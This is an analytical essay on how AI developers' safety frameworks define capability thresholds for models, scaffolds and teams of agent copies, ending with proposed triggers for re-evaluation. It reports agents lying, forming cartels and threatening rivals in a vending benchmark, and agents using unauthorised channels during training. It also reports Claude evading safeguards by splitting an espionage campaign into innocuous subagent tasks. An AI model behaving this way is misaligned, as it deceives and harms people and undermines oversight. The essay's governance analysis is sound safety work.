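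Outsiders can't easily check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help competitors. This is a drawback of thresholds for fleets, since only the company can see everything its fleet does, whereas anyone with access to a model can repeat a test of that model.

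If a model crosses the research threshold, outside experts must review any Risk Report on it that is too heavily redacted for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't make a strong argument that the risk is under control. Earlier versions of the policy committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It now presents many of its strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them alone.

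In July, Anthropic clarified that the second test measures the overall pace of progress. If AI made research dramatically faster but a chip shortage slowed it by the same amount, the company would not count the threshold as crossed. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect progress that speeds up further progress, but it makes less sense for theft. Anthropic recommends much stronger protection of the weights once a developer crosses this threshold, and a developer's chip shortage doesn't make stolen weights less useful to a thief. Such a model might still meet the first test, which depends on what the models could do rather than how fast the company is moving.

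### OpenAI's tools and access

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit about agents. Version 2, published in April 2025, applies to new or updated deployments that might reach a threshold. Its examples include frontier models, agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. A new scaffold could therefore require an assessment even if the weights stayed the same. OpenAI aims to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The framework doesn't specify how much inference to use or how many instances to run.

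In September 2026, Astra became the first model OpenAI placed at the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The framework's definition similarly refers to a "tool-augmented model".

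This wording comes close to defining capability as the best result over a set of scaffolds. The verdict applies to the weights, on the assumption that somebody will supply suitable tools. But the wording doesn't specify a budget. If one model can break into such systems for $1,000 each, and another needs 1,000 copies and $10 million, both could fit the description, but most criminal groups could afford only the first.

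OpenAI's thresholds for AI research mix several units. The High level describes a model whose effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, which implies at least one instance per researcher. There are two ways to reach the Critical level. One is a research agent that surpasses human scientists, which a tester could look for in a single scaffolded system. The other is making a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This second route measures a whole company's progress, as Anthropic's second test does, but a developer that had doubled its pace could be past Anthropic's threshold and still far short of OpenAI's.

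In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun to rewrite the framework as Astra approached the Critical level. New monitoring was adding about 20% to the computation the company used. Such overhead grows with the number of instances, so running ten times as many requires roughly ten times as much monitoring.

OpenAI has since added rules that apply to other units. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The unit is the training run, in which many instances attempt tasks while the weights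 keep changing. Testing the finished model would be too late to prevent harm during training. For example, OpenAI's old records showed agents using unauthorised channels before there was a finished model to test.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use. The company reviews a model before it moves to the next stage. It concentrates on containment during research, on alignment and monitoring during internal use, and on misuse and misalignment at scale during external use. It can also stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A job is a sensible unit for an emergency stop, because switching off one instance in a team of 1,000 would leave the other 999 running.

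A more recent proposal from OpenAI would put more weight on the model alone. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants developers to agree on thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. It suggests using *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Testers can measure perplexity without choosing a scaffold, which removes one source of disagreement. But a model's perplexity would stay the same if someone wrote software that let 10,000 copies of it work together, so the other tests would have to detect the difference.

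### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, sets *critical capability levels* at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Testers try to give the model suitable scaffolds, so that the results also reflect the systems people are likely to build with it. The company also sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model could reach a critical level between rounds of tests.

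One of Google DeepMind's critical levels covers a model that could fully automate the work of any team at Google that works on improving AI, at roughly the same cost as the team. Another covers AI progress that is substantially faster than in the past. "Any team" is a smaller unit than Anthropic's entire research staff, but the limit on cost is stricter. A fleet that could do all the work of its human colleagues at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's test but probably not Google DeepMind's.

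| Framework | What the thresholds apply to | Scaffolds in tests | Inference budget | Number of instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | "AI systems", with reports on "models" | no rule | only a cost limit for replacing research staff | no rule |
| OpenAI, version 2 | deployments of models and agentic systems | the best available | the most capable settings, but no amount | no rule |
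| Google DeepMind, 2025 | models, with likely systems in mind | suitable ones | only a cost limit for replacing a research team | no rule |

### What the system cards report

Testers can run models in teams even if their company's framework doesn't require it. The main public record of their tests is the *system card*, which a developer publishes with a new model. Despite the name, a card usually describes a model. Anthropic covers Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in a single card.

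Few system cards report tests of AI agents working as a team, and the only clear example is the card for Claude Opus 5. Anderson, of the Cooperative AI Foundation, wrote in August 2026 that system cards contained only two kinds of multi-agent evaluation. One was some basic tests of multi-agent capability in the Opus 5 card, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending businesses. Because the agents in the Arena compete, it can't show what copies of a model can achieve by working together.

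Even a market of rivals can reveal problems that a test of one agent would miss. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in the Arena. Anthropic blamed that training and some training on business tasks. It left both out of Opus 4.8's training, and the behaviour disappeared.

Anderson's count may be a little out of date, because developers have published more cards since August. It also leaves out evidence about AI research that comes from whole fleets. Mowshowitz reports that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 listed a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models listed about 1.7. These figures reflect the work of many instances, though they describe what happened at the company and don't come from a test of a team.

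So cards contain fleet-level evidence about AI research but very little about teams of copies doing other dangerous work. This imbalance is hard to justify because attackers can use teams too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude for espionage. The work got past Anthropic's safeguards because Claude split the campaign into harmless-looking tasks, which subagents carried out. Testing how often one instance refuses to conduct an espionage campaign would have poorly predicted whether this approach would work.

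Cost alone can't explain the lack of team tests. Moonshot published team scores for Kimi K2.5 because the ability to direct subagents helps sell the model, and Anthropic gave 1,000 agents one day to prove a theorem. A developer that can afford demonstrations on this scale can afford a few dangerous-capability tests with teams, at least for the models it markets as good at directing them.

Misalignment may be harder to study this way. Anderson worries that something in a shared environment, such as a company's main code repository, could make many instances misbehave at once. This could happen even if the model had no hidden goals that lasted across tasks, so evidence that it has none wouldn't rule out the danger. Anderson finds Anthropic's August report generally thoughtful but thinks it underestimates such widespread failures. To test for them, testers would need to run many instances in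 one environment, add suspicious material, and watch how far the effects spread.

METR tried a larger unit of assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assesses misalignment risks from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An assessment like this can take account of how a company uses its agents, and it doesn't have to wait for a new model.

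### What should trigger a new evaluation?

Anthropic's policy used to set definite triggers for reassessing a model. Version 2.0, from October 2024, required a comprehensive assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of improvements had accumulated since the model's original training. The second trigger is the important one for scaffolds and teams because it didn't depend on new weights.

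Version 3.4 has neither trigger. Between regular reports, Anthropic must publish a new analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither rule mentions a better scaffold for an existing model. The regular reports cover every public model, including old ones, every three to six months, but the policy doesn't require anyone to repeat an old model's tests.

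Anthropic had good reason to loosen the old rules. The first version of the policy called for assessments every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed its teams toward frequent tests instead of thorough ones. A strict timetable is of little use if it leaves testers no time for basic methods. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods such as *best-of-N*, which means making several attempts and keeping the best. This is about the simplest way to use several copies of a model. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the omission had led it to substantially underestimate its models' capabilities.

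A long gap between tests is also risky because a fleet's cost could fall to the limit before the next test. In the invented example, the fleet cost eight times as much as the staff, and a fall of 37.5% would bring it to the limit of five. If costs fell steadily by 61% a year, this would take six months, the longest gap the policy allows between reports. A fall this large could also come from two changes that might not seem alarming separately, as in the table, where computation became 20% cheaper and a better scaffold saved a quarter of the tokens.

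A better rule would combine the regular reviews with triggers that are cheap to watch:

| Trigger | Why it matters | How the developer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| New weights or substantial further training | the model itself may be more capable | it did the training |
| A new kind of tool, memory or permission | the same weights can do or reach more | it reviews changes to its products |
| The cost of finishing a standard set of tasks halves | attackers and staff can afford larger teams | it reruns the tasks every month |
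| The largest job is four times the size of the largest tested team | nobody has tested what customers or staff are now doing | it checks its usage records |
| Another company publishes a strong model | a mixed team may be able to do more than either model alone | it follows releases |
| Runs or jobs influence each other unexpectedly | earlier results may describe the wrong unit | it investigates incidents |

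The numbers are only starting points. Suppose a developer has tested a team of 100 copies that used 200 million output tokens, and a customer then runs 1,000 copies that use 2 billion. The customer's job is ten times the size of the tested one, so it sets off the fourth trigger.

After a trigger, the developer could spend a day running a small set of tasks in the new arrangement before deciding whether to run a full evaluation. If its safety margin allows for a fourfold rise in the odds of success, it could start the full evaluation when the odds have doubled, which would use up half of that margin. Most changes would then require only the short check, so the developer would avoid the hurried testing that Anthropic complained about.

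Alternatively, the developer could limit each job to the largest team size it has tested, and raise the limit after testing a larger team. Customers who wanted bigger teams would then give it a commercial reason to do the tests. The developer can enforce this limit only on its own servers, so a developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to test larger teams first.
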